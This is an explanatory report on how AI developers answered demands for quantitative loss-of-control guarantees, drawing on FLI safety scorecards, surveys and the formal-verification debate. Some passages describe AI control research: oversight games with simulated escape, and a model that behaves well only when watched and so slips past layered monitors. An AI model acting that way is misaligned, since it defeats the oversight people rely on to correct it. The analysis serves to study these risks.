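# How frontier AI developers have answered demands for quantitative safety guarantees

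## What the developers were asked to guarantee

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, a loose group of scientists and campaigners has asked them for a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a justified statement that the probability of a specified harm is below a stated number. These critics worry most about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

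Much of the pressure has come through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded and now leads. In 2023 the Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in building powerful AI. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), more than 33,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, whose company is one of the five discussed here.

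OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse Spark models. xAI, Musk's company, makes Grok. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the company under a newer name, SpaceXAI.

### Proof, bound and estimate

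People who ask these companies to "prove it's safe" may want any of three things, and the three differ a great deal in difficulty.

A proof shows mathematically that a system meets a specification, under stated assumptions about the world. Formal verification means checking by computer that such a proof is correct. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of the seL4 microkernel, an operating-system core whose makers produced formal proofs of its properties.

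A bound is a justified upper limit on the probability of harm. For example, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

An estimate is the developer's own best figure for the probability, with the reasoning shown so that outsiders can challenge it. A company might write that it puts the chance of losing control of its next model at 2%, then list the tests and judgements behind that figure. Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of powerful AI escaping human control at roughly 10% to 20%. A range given without reasoning would not meet the demand, and a chief executive's personal view is different from a company's official assessment.

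A company can satisfy one of these requests and fail the others. It could publish an honest, well-argued estimate of 15%, which would meet the demand for an estimate but exceed any bound that a regulator would plausibly set. It could also prove that its software meets a specification, but the specification could be wrong. Such a proof provides only verification ("did I build the system right?"), which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes in its glossary from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Employees of all five companies contributed to that document as individuals, not on their employers' behalf.

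### How a bound would come about

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what a guarantee would consist of. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Another author, Christian Szegedy, listed xAI as an affiliation, but the paper is not an xAI position.

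Quantitative safety guarantees require three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification, according to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier could only check which outputs follow from which inputs. That isn't enough to verify a property like "no one gets hurt", because whether an output hurts someone depends on what happens after the system produces it.

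The self-driving car example shows what goes into each part. The specification is a ranked set of rules, some of which can be limits on probabilities. The world model covers other road users and their behavior, the weather, the road layout and the rest of the car's machinery. Engineers also add monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions hold while the car is driving. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller core set of safety rules.

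The strongest form of certificate is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which means that the true probability cannot exceed the bound, given the world model. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimated upper bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. This estimate comes from an algorithm with known mathematical behaviour, not from an executive's guess.

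"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a standardised set of tests is level 2. Automated tools that search for inputs that make the system fail are around the middle. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can run for a finite time and still show how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Level 9 requires a sound bound, and a formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Most of what companies do before a release belongs at the lower levels, because testers can miss things. OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

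The paper gives a small example of how a proof about a model becomes a probability about the real world. Suppose the verifier proves that a system stays within its specification for n steps, according to the world model, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system will stay within the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes 10,000 steps, the probability of failure is at most about 1%. So even a flawless proof leaves some real-world risk, and the size of that risk depends on ε. The proof can't supply ε. Somebody has to justify it with evidence about how well the world model predicts, which brings back much of the difficulty that the proof seemed to remove.

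Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model. First, the calculation can include uncertainty about the model, which weakens the guarantee but does not eliminate it. Second, an AI able to carry out an elaborate plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so if the danger is real, good enough models must be possible. Third, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

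The last reply is strong. The reply about dangerous AI is weaker, because people would want to inspect the model before switching the AI on, and they can't inspect a model inside a powerful AI, even if it is accurate. The authors partly concede this. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing a set of ways people might behave and requiring the verifier to clear every one. This is cautious, but it makes a certificate harder to obtain.

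Specifications are also hard to write, because nobody has an agreed formal definition of "harm", and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on facts far outside the conversation. The authors therefore suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials. They think developers should have to show that AI above some level of risk or capability is safe, and that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be decided by collective deliberation.

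Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for more a year earlier. They argued that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. In their scheme, software comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and chips run only software that has such a proof. Even an untrustworthy superintelligence could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof takes little computation and no intelligence can prove something false. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed software to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code that a computer can check. All five companies sell neural networks, so they would need a different kind of product to meet this demand.

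### The numbers the critics named

Russell named the strictest figure. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a Future of Life Institute announcement, Cumming (2025) quotes Russell as asking the companies for "proof" that they can reduce the yearly chance of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he likened to the requirements for nuclear reactors. Davies quoted the same words for Euronews in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. Despite the word "proof", this is a demand for a bound, since it sets a maximum probability per year.

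The American limit that Engels and colleagues cite for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year, which is ten thousand times looser than Russell's figure. There is a good case for a stricter limit on AI because losing control of advanced AI would be far worse than a damaged core, but the reactor standard doesn't itself justify Russell's figure. To meet that figure under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a system that takes one step per second all year would need a world model whose chance of error at each step stayed below about three in ten million billion.

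Russell added that the companies admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, but can't justify or improve those numbers. In the quotation, he doesn't attribute the figures to particular companies or give a time period, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly target. Davies asked the companies to respond to the scorecard as a whole, and two did. An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's safety research, safeguards and testing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson pointed to the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its published policy on severe risks. Neither statement, as Davies quotes it, contains a probability. Anthropic, Meta and xAI had not replied, which shouldn't count as a refusal.

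Tegmark wants developers to estimate the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, his paper with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this probability the "Compton constant" and proposes that developers calculate it. "They have to calculate the percentage," Tegmark told the Guardian. His own estimate of the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat was 90%. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a number, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

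The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. According to the Guardian, Compton approved the first atomic bomb test in 1945 after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. The history is less certain. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the same odds, but Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, quotes the 1959 magazine article behind the story, which gives three in one million. Engels and colleagues use three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, rejected all such figures, saying that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. The project's physicists were reassured by something closer to a proof under physical assumptions than to a percentage. They had worked out that a heated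 patch of air would always lose more energy to radiation than it gained from fusion.

Engels and colleagues have no comparable theory of AI and don't claim one. They had language models play games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, the estimated success rate was 9.4% in a simulated escape and 51.7% in a debate, where a judge picking sides at random would be right half the time. They show how they calculated these estimates and acknowledge that the games are simplified. They leave a realistic value for the Compton constant to future work, so Tegmark's 90% is best read as one scientist's judgement.

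Russell's figure is a yearly risk and the Compton constant is the risk in a single episode, but the same paper gives a formula that connects them. If control is at stake once in every interval τ and is lost each time with probability p, the chance of still having it after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With one episode a year and a p of one in ten, the chance of keeping control falls to 50% after about six and a half years. With Russell's figure of one in a hundred million, it takes about 69 million years to fall that far.

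### The AI Safety Index

The companies face these demands most regularly in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard first published in 2024. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes it as a semiannual ranking and reports that Anthropic placed first in July 2026. That edition assesses nine companies, including all five discussed here, on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

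The Institute gathers public documents and test results, and sends each company a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The Institute publishes their average score, on the American scale from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and keeps the individual grades confidential.

In July 2026 the Index recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. It gave xAI the more basic advice to build a substantial safety team.

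The Institute calls the panel independent, but Russell sits on it and Tegmark is the Institute's president, so the companies are graded partly by people who had already told them what a good answer would look like. The grades are expert opinion rather than measurement, but they come with written justifications, and the overlap is no reason to dismiss them. The survey is a better guide to the companies' positions because they answer it in their own words.

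## What the companies told the scorecard, 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute has sent the companies a survey for each of its four scorecards. In the first survey, in 2024, it asked them directly for a probability, and only one of the five companies discussed here completed it. The later surveys have dealt mostly with whistleblowing, outside testing and safety procedures, so most of what the companies have told the Institute concerns policies and plans.

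### The question about an acceptable chance of catastrophe

For its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute sent 85 questions to six companies: the five covered here and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In question 38, the Institute asked each company whether it sets its risk tolerance in advance and invited it to describe any quantitative risk thresholds. In question 84, the Institute asked whether the company would pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high and, if so, what probability of catastrophe was the highest it would accept without pausing.

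An answer to question 84 would have given the public a company's own number to debate, but it would not have been a safety guarantee. A company that wrote "2%" would have stated its limit without showing that its systems stayed under it. The question also set no time period, so nobody could have compared the answer directly with Russell's yearly figure of one in a hundred million.

OpenAI declined to give the Future of Life Institute any information. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not fill in the survey and instead emailed links to material they had already published. Anthropic listed fourteen links, starting with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and wrote that the Institute would find answers to many of the questions there. Meta sent five, on its Llama models, cybersecurity tests and case for open-source AI. Google DeepMind sorted its links under headings that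 followed the survey's categories. It pointed to nine interviews and talks for the views of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his co-founder Shane Legg. Interviews are a poor source for a company's risk limit, since Hassabis gives his own views in them unless he says otherwise. None of the three emails, as the Institute reproduced them, contains a probability.

xAI and Zhipu did fill in the survey. To question 38, xAI answered: "It will in its upcoming 'RSP.'" The initials stand for responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for a safety framework, which others in the field had picked up. xAI left question 84 blank, and so did Zhipu. Asked for its plan for existential safety, xAI linked to the blog post that announced Grok, in which it had named formal guarantees for computer code as a research goal.

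Some of xAI's other answers did describe limits, but these were limits on what a model can do. The Institute asked whether the company had set a risk or capability threshold beyond which it would not make a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) freely available. xAI wrote "Expert-level virologist-level and cyberattack on critical infrastructure-level", and gave the same answer about restricting further training by customers and about screening them. When the Institute asked about testing for dangerous abilities during training, xAI replied that this did not apply yet because its models were "not frontier". Neither xAI nor Zhipu ticked the box for having formally specified a risk threshold that would make them withdraw a model quickly.

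The person who filled in xAI's form called himself Dan, and said the company's internal audit consisted of him looking around and going to "various random meetings". This was presumably Dan Hendrycks, whom the Institute later listed as xAI's safety adviser. xAI had no safety team at the time, though it said interviews were starting. The answers are official, since the company submitted them, but they read like one adviser's quick notes, so they are weak evidence of what Musk would have accepted.

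Only Zhipu gave a figure. Under "content security", it reported a target of zero for the most serious leaks and a rate of 0.02% for others. This looks like a limit on how often forbidden content gets past the company's filters. If the percentage refers to a share of outputs, it would allow 200 failures per million, which may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward text but would be absurd for working instructions to make a pathogen. Zhipu's answer fit the question, because the Institute had asked for "any quantitative risk thresholds" without specifying a harm, and a filter's failure rate does measure a risk. Anyone who wants a figure for catastrophic risk has to ask for it specifically, as in question 84.

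The Future of Life Institute lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that didn't engage with its survey. The two companies that completed it ranked first and second in that domain. In the domain then called existential safety strategy, reviewers could award an A only for "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI. A B required a strategy that would very likely work, so a company could have earned one without offering any number. Anthropic received the highest grade in this domain, a D+. One reviewer, commenting on Anthropic's strategy, called for a move towards logical or quantitative guarantees.

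### A plan in place of a number

For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute cut the survey to 34 questions and dropped both requests for a number. It wanted to focus on matters companies rarely disclosed, and almost half of the new survey was about whistleblowing. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu replied. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, a second Chinese developer, did not.

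The closest question to question 84 was now whether the company had a plan for keeping the AGI it was trying to build controllable, safe and beneficial. xAI answered "No, but we're working on it". OpenAI and Zhipu both chose "Yes, internally", and Zhipu explained that it preferred not to publish a plan while its models were still short of AGI.

OpenAI's answer is hard to interpret because the Institute offered no option for a company that thought its plan was already public. The three choices were no, no but in progress, and yes but only internally, with a request to explain why the plan was unpublished. OpenAI may have been such a company, since it gave no reason for secrecy and linked to a public page about its approach to safety and alignment. The reviewers evidently did not think the page amounted to a coherent plan of action, because they complained that no company had one. A "yes" also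 doesn't show how likely the plan is to work, since a company could have a detailed plan and privately give it even odds.

The survey answers also need checking against the public record. All three companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had published a safety framework and were implementing it. Yet the Institute gave Zhipu an F for safety frameworks because it had not published one, and xAI's framework was still a draft. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. The survey answers are therefore better evidence of what a company is prepared to state in public than of what it does.

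The survey did not ask about numbers, so the Institute's staff looked for them in published documents. For each company, they recorded whether it had given its own quantitative assessment of how likely any strategy for aligning or controlling AI was to succeed. They found no such assessment from any of the seven companies.

This finding is more telling than any answer in the survey, because the test was so lenient. A company could pass with a plain estimate, such as a sentence giving the plan a 70% chance of working, and didn't need a proof or a bound. The companies' documents also had ample room for an estimate. Google DeepMind's technical report on AGI safety ran to about 80,000 words, and the frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI to about 10,000 each. Some of this material referred to levels of risk without giving figures for them. Anthropic undertook to explain how it had brought the risks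 from misaligned models down to "acceptable levels", and Google DeepMind wanted developers to show that the likelihood of harm from a deceptive model was "low enough for safe deployment".

The reviewers also found that no company had provided stronger guarantees, either formal safety proofs or probabilistic risk bounds, for the technology it was trying to build. One reviewer wrote that companies working on AGI have to show that the risks are below an acceptable threshold, and that none had a plan for doing this. The panel thought Google DeepMind's documentation was well considered but saw no solid basis in it for judging the risks acceptably low. Russell's place on the panel may explain why the reviewers looked for bounds, but the finding doesn't depend on sharing his standards, because a single published bound from any company would have refuted it.

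### More replies, still no probability

Five of the eight companies replied to the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind completed it for the first time, and OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai also replied. Meta was among the three that did not reply.

The survey had the same four parts as in July and one additional question, on whistleblowing, so the request for a number seems not to have returned. The Institute's main complaint had changed slightly. It wrote that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai were now speaking more openly about existential risk, but that this had not yet led to "quantitative safety plans" or to credible ways of monitoring and controlling models inside the companies. The Institute told every company either to present a credible plan for controlling AGI or to make clear that it did not intend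 to build AGI.

xAI had by then kept its promise of a year earlier. It had turned its draft into a formal framework, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with quantitative thresholds. The reviewers objected that the framework covered few risks and didn't specify what xAI would do if a model crossed a threshold. Meta's new framework had what the Institute called the only outcome-based thresholds, meaning that Meta defined them by the harm a model could bring about. Here the objection was that Meta had set the trigger for action too high. Both companies had moved some way towards what the Institute wanted, and both still got an F for existential safety.

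The Future of Life Institute sent its survey for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to nine companies in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and, for the first time, Meta returned it. xAI, which had answered all three earlier surveys, did not reply, and the Institute gives no reason. The Institute describes this survey as largely consistent with the previous ones, apart from new detail about the ties between companies and their outside evaluators.

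All five companies have filled in at least one survey: OpenAI and xAI three each, Anthropic and Google DeepMind two each, and Meta one. But only xAI seems to have returned a form that contained question 84, because the other four began to take part after the Institute had stopped asking it.

The reviewers' findings in July 2026 were much like those of the year before. Thresholds in the companies' frameworks were "rarely quantitative", so the public could hardly tell what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. The reviewers thought even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for the most advanced systems. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk sensible but "entirely inadequate". The reviewers judged xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding, because the company had named nobody with the authority to act on them.

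Question 84 would also be harder to ask today, because it presupposed that a company might be willing to pause. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their earlier pledges to pause.

### The grades for existential safety

Reviewers grade each company's preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This is the part of the scorecard closest to the demand for guarantees. The grades below come from each edition's scorecard.

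| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |

The Institute writes in the July 2026 edition that no company exceeds a C-. This is true, but it suggests that at least one company earned a C-. The highest grade in both of the edition's tables is a D+.

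Small changes in the table deserve little weight. In July 2025, OpenAI's F represented an average of 0.67 and Google DeepMind's D- an average of 0.77, a gap of a tenth of a point. The panel also changed between editions, and Bengio, for instance, graded only the first. The reviewers explained OpenAI's drop that July by the loss of most of its researchers in this area and its failure to keep commitments to its "superalignment" team, not by anything to do with numbers. OpenAI had set up that team in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence and disbanded it a year later. Of the three leading companies, only OpenAI returned the survey that time, and it got the lowest existential-safety grade of the three.

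The grades also measure much more than guarantees. Reviewers consider published safety research, monitoring inside the company and support for outside researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest in July 2026 only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute. So the gap between Anthropic's D+ and Meta's F doesn't show that Anthropic is closer to a bound.

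The companies have said little publicly about these grades beyond the statements OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave Davies about the December 2025 scorecard.

### Why an unanswered question proves little

Anthropic and xAI did not reply to Davies, though both had filled in the Institute's own survey for the same edition. Davies's article alone would have made both look unwilling to engage. A single survey could mislead in the same way. Anthropic and Google DeepMind returned nothing in July 2025 but completed the survey five months later, while xAI had completed it earlier and returned nothing in 2026. Nothing in the scorecards suggests that any of the three had changed its mind about quantitative guarantees in between. Whether a company replies probably depends on more ordinary things, such as who has the time and whether the person who filled in the last form still works there.

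xAI's blank answer to question 84 is also hard to interpret. The company may have had no figure, been unwilling to pause at any figure, or had nobody with the authority to name one. Lawyers would also have had reason to object, since opponents would quote an "acceptable" chance of global catastrophe at later hearings. In the same part of the survey, xAI and Zhipu also left out their definitions of AGI safety and AGI alignment and their plans for aligning superintelligent AI. These questions came at the end of the very long 2024 form, which may partly explain the blanks.

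A company that could show its risk to be one in a million would have good reason to publish the figure. It would reassure customers and regulators, and in the first two editions it would have made the company the only one able to get an A. No company has published such a figure, which suggests that none has one that is both low and defensible. But the lack of a published figure doesn't show whether a company has never tried to estimate the risk, has a rough estimate that it finds embarrassing, or thinks any such figure would be meaningless. A critic would want to argue with each of these positions differently.

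Silence about particular models is uninformative for another reason. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities if testing showed that a model exceeded the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI and xAI both answered that they had none, so a model from either company could still have exceeded its threshold without any announcement.

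The survey's instructions weaken the inference further. In 2025 the Institute told companies they could skip any difficult or inconvenient question. It also asked them not to share confidential information, because it planned to publish every response in full. A company with a private estimate of the chance of losing control could therefore have left it out and still followed the instructions.

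## The reply that no guarantee is possible yet

The surveys show what the companies left out but don't explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of their approach to safety. Both imply that the science needed for a guarantee doesn't exist yet, and that developers will have to learn it by building systems, watching them and fixing what goes wrong. Neither company was writing to Russell or Tegmark, and neither directly addresses the demand for a probability. The detailed arguments against guarantees come mostly from individuals, some of whom worked for these companies but spoke only for themselves.

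### Learning from systems instead of theory

OpenAI's policy statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company no longer expects AGI to arrive in a single jump. Under that earlier view, developers could only practise for the moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, each providing evidence about the next. OpenAI gets much of that evidence by releasing the systems, which it calls iterative deployment and places under the principle of "embracing uncertainty".

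This is a serious argument against demanding a guarantee in advance, because a proof rests on assumptions about what could go wrong, and OpenAI doesn't think anyone can predict all the problems from theory. But OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. That caution applies to iterative deployment too, since it makes a good record with today's model only weak evidence about its successor.

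OpenAI also doesn't expect any single measure to make AI safe, so it layers several: training models in safety values, hardening them against hostile inputs, monitoring them after release and securing its computers. It takes the idea from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars. An incident would happen only if every layer failed. If three layers each miss one dangerous event in a hundred and fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But a model that had learned to behave well whenever people were watching might get past all three in the same way, and the combined miss rate could then be close to one in a hundred. OpenAI's statement doesn't give a miss rate for each layer or estimate how often they would fail together.

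OpenAI writes that quantifying risks helps guide its research, and that future AI might make formal verification practical at a scale people couldn't manage. It also suggests that if a model were too risky to release, it might instead release tools or technologies the model had developed. This is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, in which AI writes checkable software and people run only the software. They would make that the rule, whereas OpenAI mentions it as one option among several.

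Anthropic's company policy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), stated that nobody had worked out how to train very powerful AI to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic preferred experiments to theory partly because theory had misled the field before. Researchers had long worried that neural networks would get stuck in local minima, mediocre solutions that no small adjustment improves, but they were surprised by adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them. A safety proof from that period could easily have ruled out local minima and missed adversarial examples.

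Anthropic uses the words "we cannot guarantee" about the success of its research, not the safety of a model. The same caveat applies to any research programme. On safety, Anthropic described three scenarios without committing to one. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build it.

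I think — no company's text puts it this way, but this is the strongest case for the reply.

A developer that can't tell which scenario it is in can't honestly offer a bound on the risk, because the risk would be tiny in the first scenario and overwhelming in the last.

Anthropic's official position in 2023 was that it could not yet give guarantees but hoped to eventually. It called interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, a "big, risky bet" that might one day allow something like a code review. Reviewers would either find the unsafe parts of a model or "provide strong guarantees of safety".

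In his essay *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman set out an interim plan to catch and correct failures without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. The plan is his own and not company policy. It asks less of developers because they need to know only how to notice when a model has gone wrong, not how to train one that never does. But a bound on the risk would then depend on the chance that a serious failure gets past every check, and nobody can count the failures that go unnoticed. Developers can plant faults and see how many the checks catch, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one a model is hiding.

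### What a proof would have to cover

The fullest technical case against guarantees comes from two people who like formal verification. In his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that strong proofs about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made a similar case in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, works at Anthropic but stressed that the views were his own. He and Dickson were both responding to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

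The first difficulty is writing the specification. OpenAI holds that people can't turn all human values into explicit rules, because there is no single moral or social norm. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph posted out of context can mislead people but a rule against false statements wouldn't cover it. A chatbot's answer might also end up in a political speech, a social media post or a private email, so the developer can't know in advance whose beliefs the specification has to protect.

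Even with an adequate definition of harm, the verifier would need a model of whatever the AI might affect, including human bodies. Dickson uses the example of a machine that makes DNA to order, and argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person means simulating both for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a person would also require accurate starting data. Google scientists produced 1,400 terabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would produce more than a billion terabytes. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

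The AI itself is another obstacle. According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools. Treating a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant to the real system. The easiest properties to state are also not the ones people care about. An engineer might prove that a model's next-word probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but would learn nothing from this about what happens after someone reads the words.

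Space engineers have faced this gap between software and outcomes before. Dickson describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance lander's software to fail during the descent to Mars. The proof didn't cover hardware faults such as a bad transistor, and it didn't guarantee a successful landing. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for roughly a fifth of the failure risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

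Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that the three-part design moves the problem without solving it. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues' own formula supports him to some extent, because the world model's error rate has to come from outside the proof.

### Guarantees that cover less

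Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She largely agreed that the inner workings of large models are intractable, and her approach instead puts a checker between the model and the world. In a comment on her essay, Omohundro explained that the AI can run any computation, but it has to submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before letting anything through. This answers the objection about network size, but it doesn't help a company whose product is free-form text, because nobody can write the specification that the text would have to meet.

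Ammann also thinks the critics ask too much of a world model. It has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it needn't be exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. For viruses, she would compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. The checker would block any virus whose proteins might get it into a cell, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies.

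She admits that a full system built on this idea is beyond current capabilities. The bound would also cover only infection, not harm in general. Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell, with no need for a viral protein.

Omohundro's answer on DNA is simpler and more convincing. A biosafety board, for example, could keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Omohundro and Tegmark never wanted the machine to work out which sequences are safe. Engineers would then have to prove something about a computer and its hardware, not about human biology. The guarantee would be only as good as the board's list, but people already know how to work on making such a list. Dickson's objection still applies to Dalrymple and colleagues, whom he quotes as wanting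 to bound the risk that a given sequence would be used harmfully.

Dickson was also wrong to suggest that advocates mostly want failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, replying to him online, noted that a safety specification can itself contain probabilities of harm. Guarantees can also be limited in time. Ammann describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a cautious backup. The verifier checks that the system will stay in a state from which the backup could recover over the next couple of steps, rather than proving that the advanced controller will behave well forever. If that check fails, the backup takes over. This makes sense for a power grid, where engineers have a good idea of which states are recoverable. It is much less clear what the backup would do once an AI had copied itself to somebody else's computer.

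Ammann recommends starting with fields that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Tegmark has started with ordinary software. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he said his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal, as part of a wider effort to have AI write programs together with proofs.

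Ammann's essay did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment on it, he complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He acknowledged that the two claims often come from different advocates. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

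His complaint is fair for general-purpose models. A verified grid controller would be useful and would leave a rogue AI one less target, but it wouldn't let OpenAI state the chance of losing control of its next GPT model. The technical objections to proofs and sound bounds for such a model are strong, but they are much weaker against estimates. Dickson himself writes that the advocates' claims would be "much more reasonable" if they wanted formal models only for rough estimates of failure rates. A company that can't prove anything about its model can still publish its best guess about the risk and the reasoning behind it.

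### The comparison with jet engines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made the best-known version of the argument that engineering will take the place of proof. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time but was giving his own opinion, not Meta's policy. He has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs.

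LeCun said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that engineers made jet engines safe by refining the designs for decades, not by discovering a general principle of jet-engine safety. Passengers can now fly halfway round the world on two engines. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with no "mathematical proof that the system can be safe". Developers would add guardrails and correct them when the system did something unexpected. He dismissed as ridiculous the idea that a slight mistake would kill everyone.

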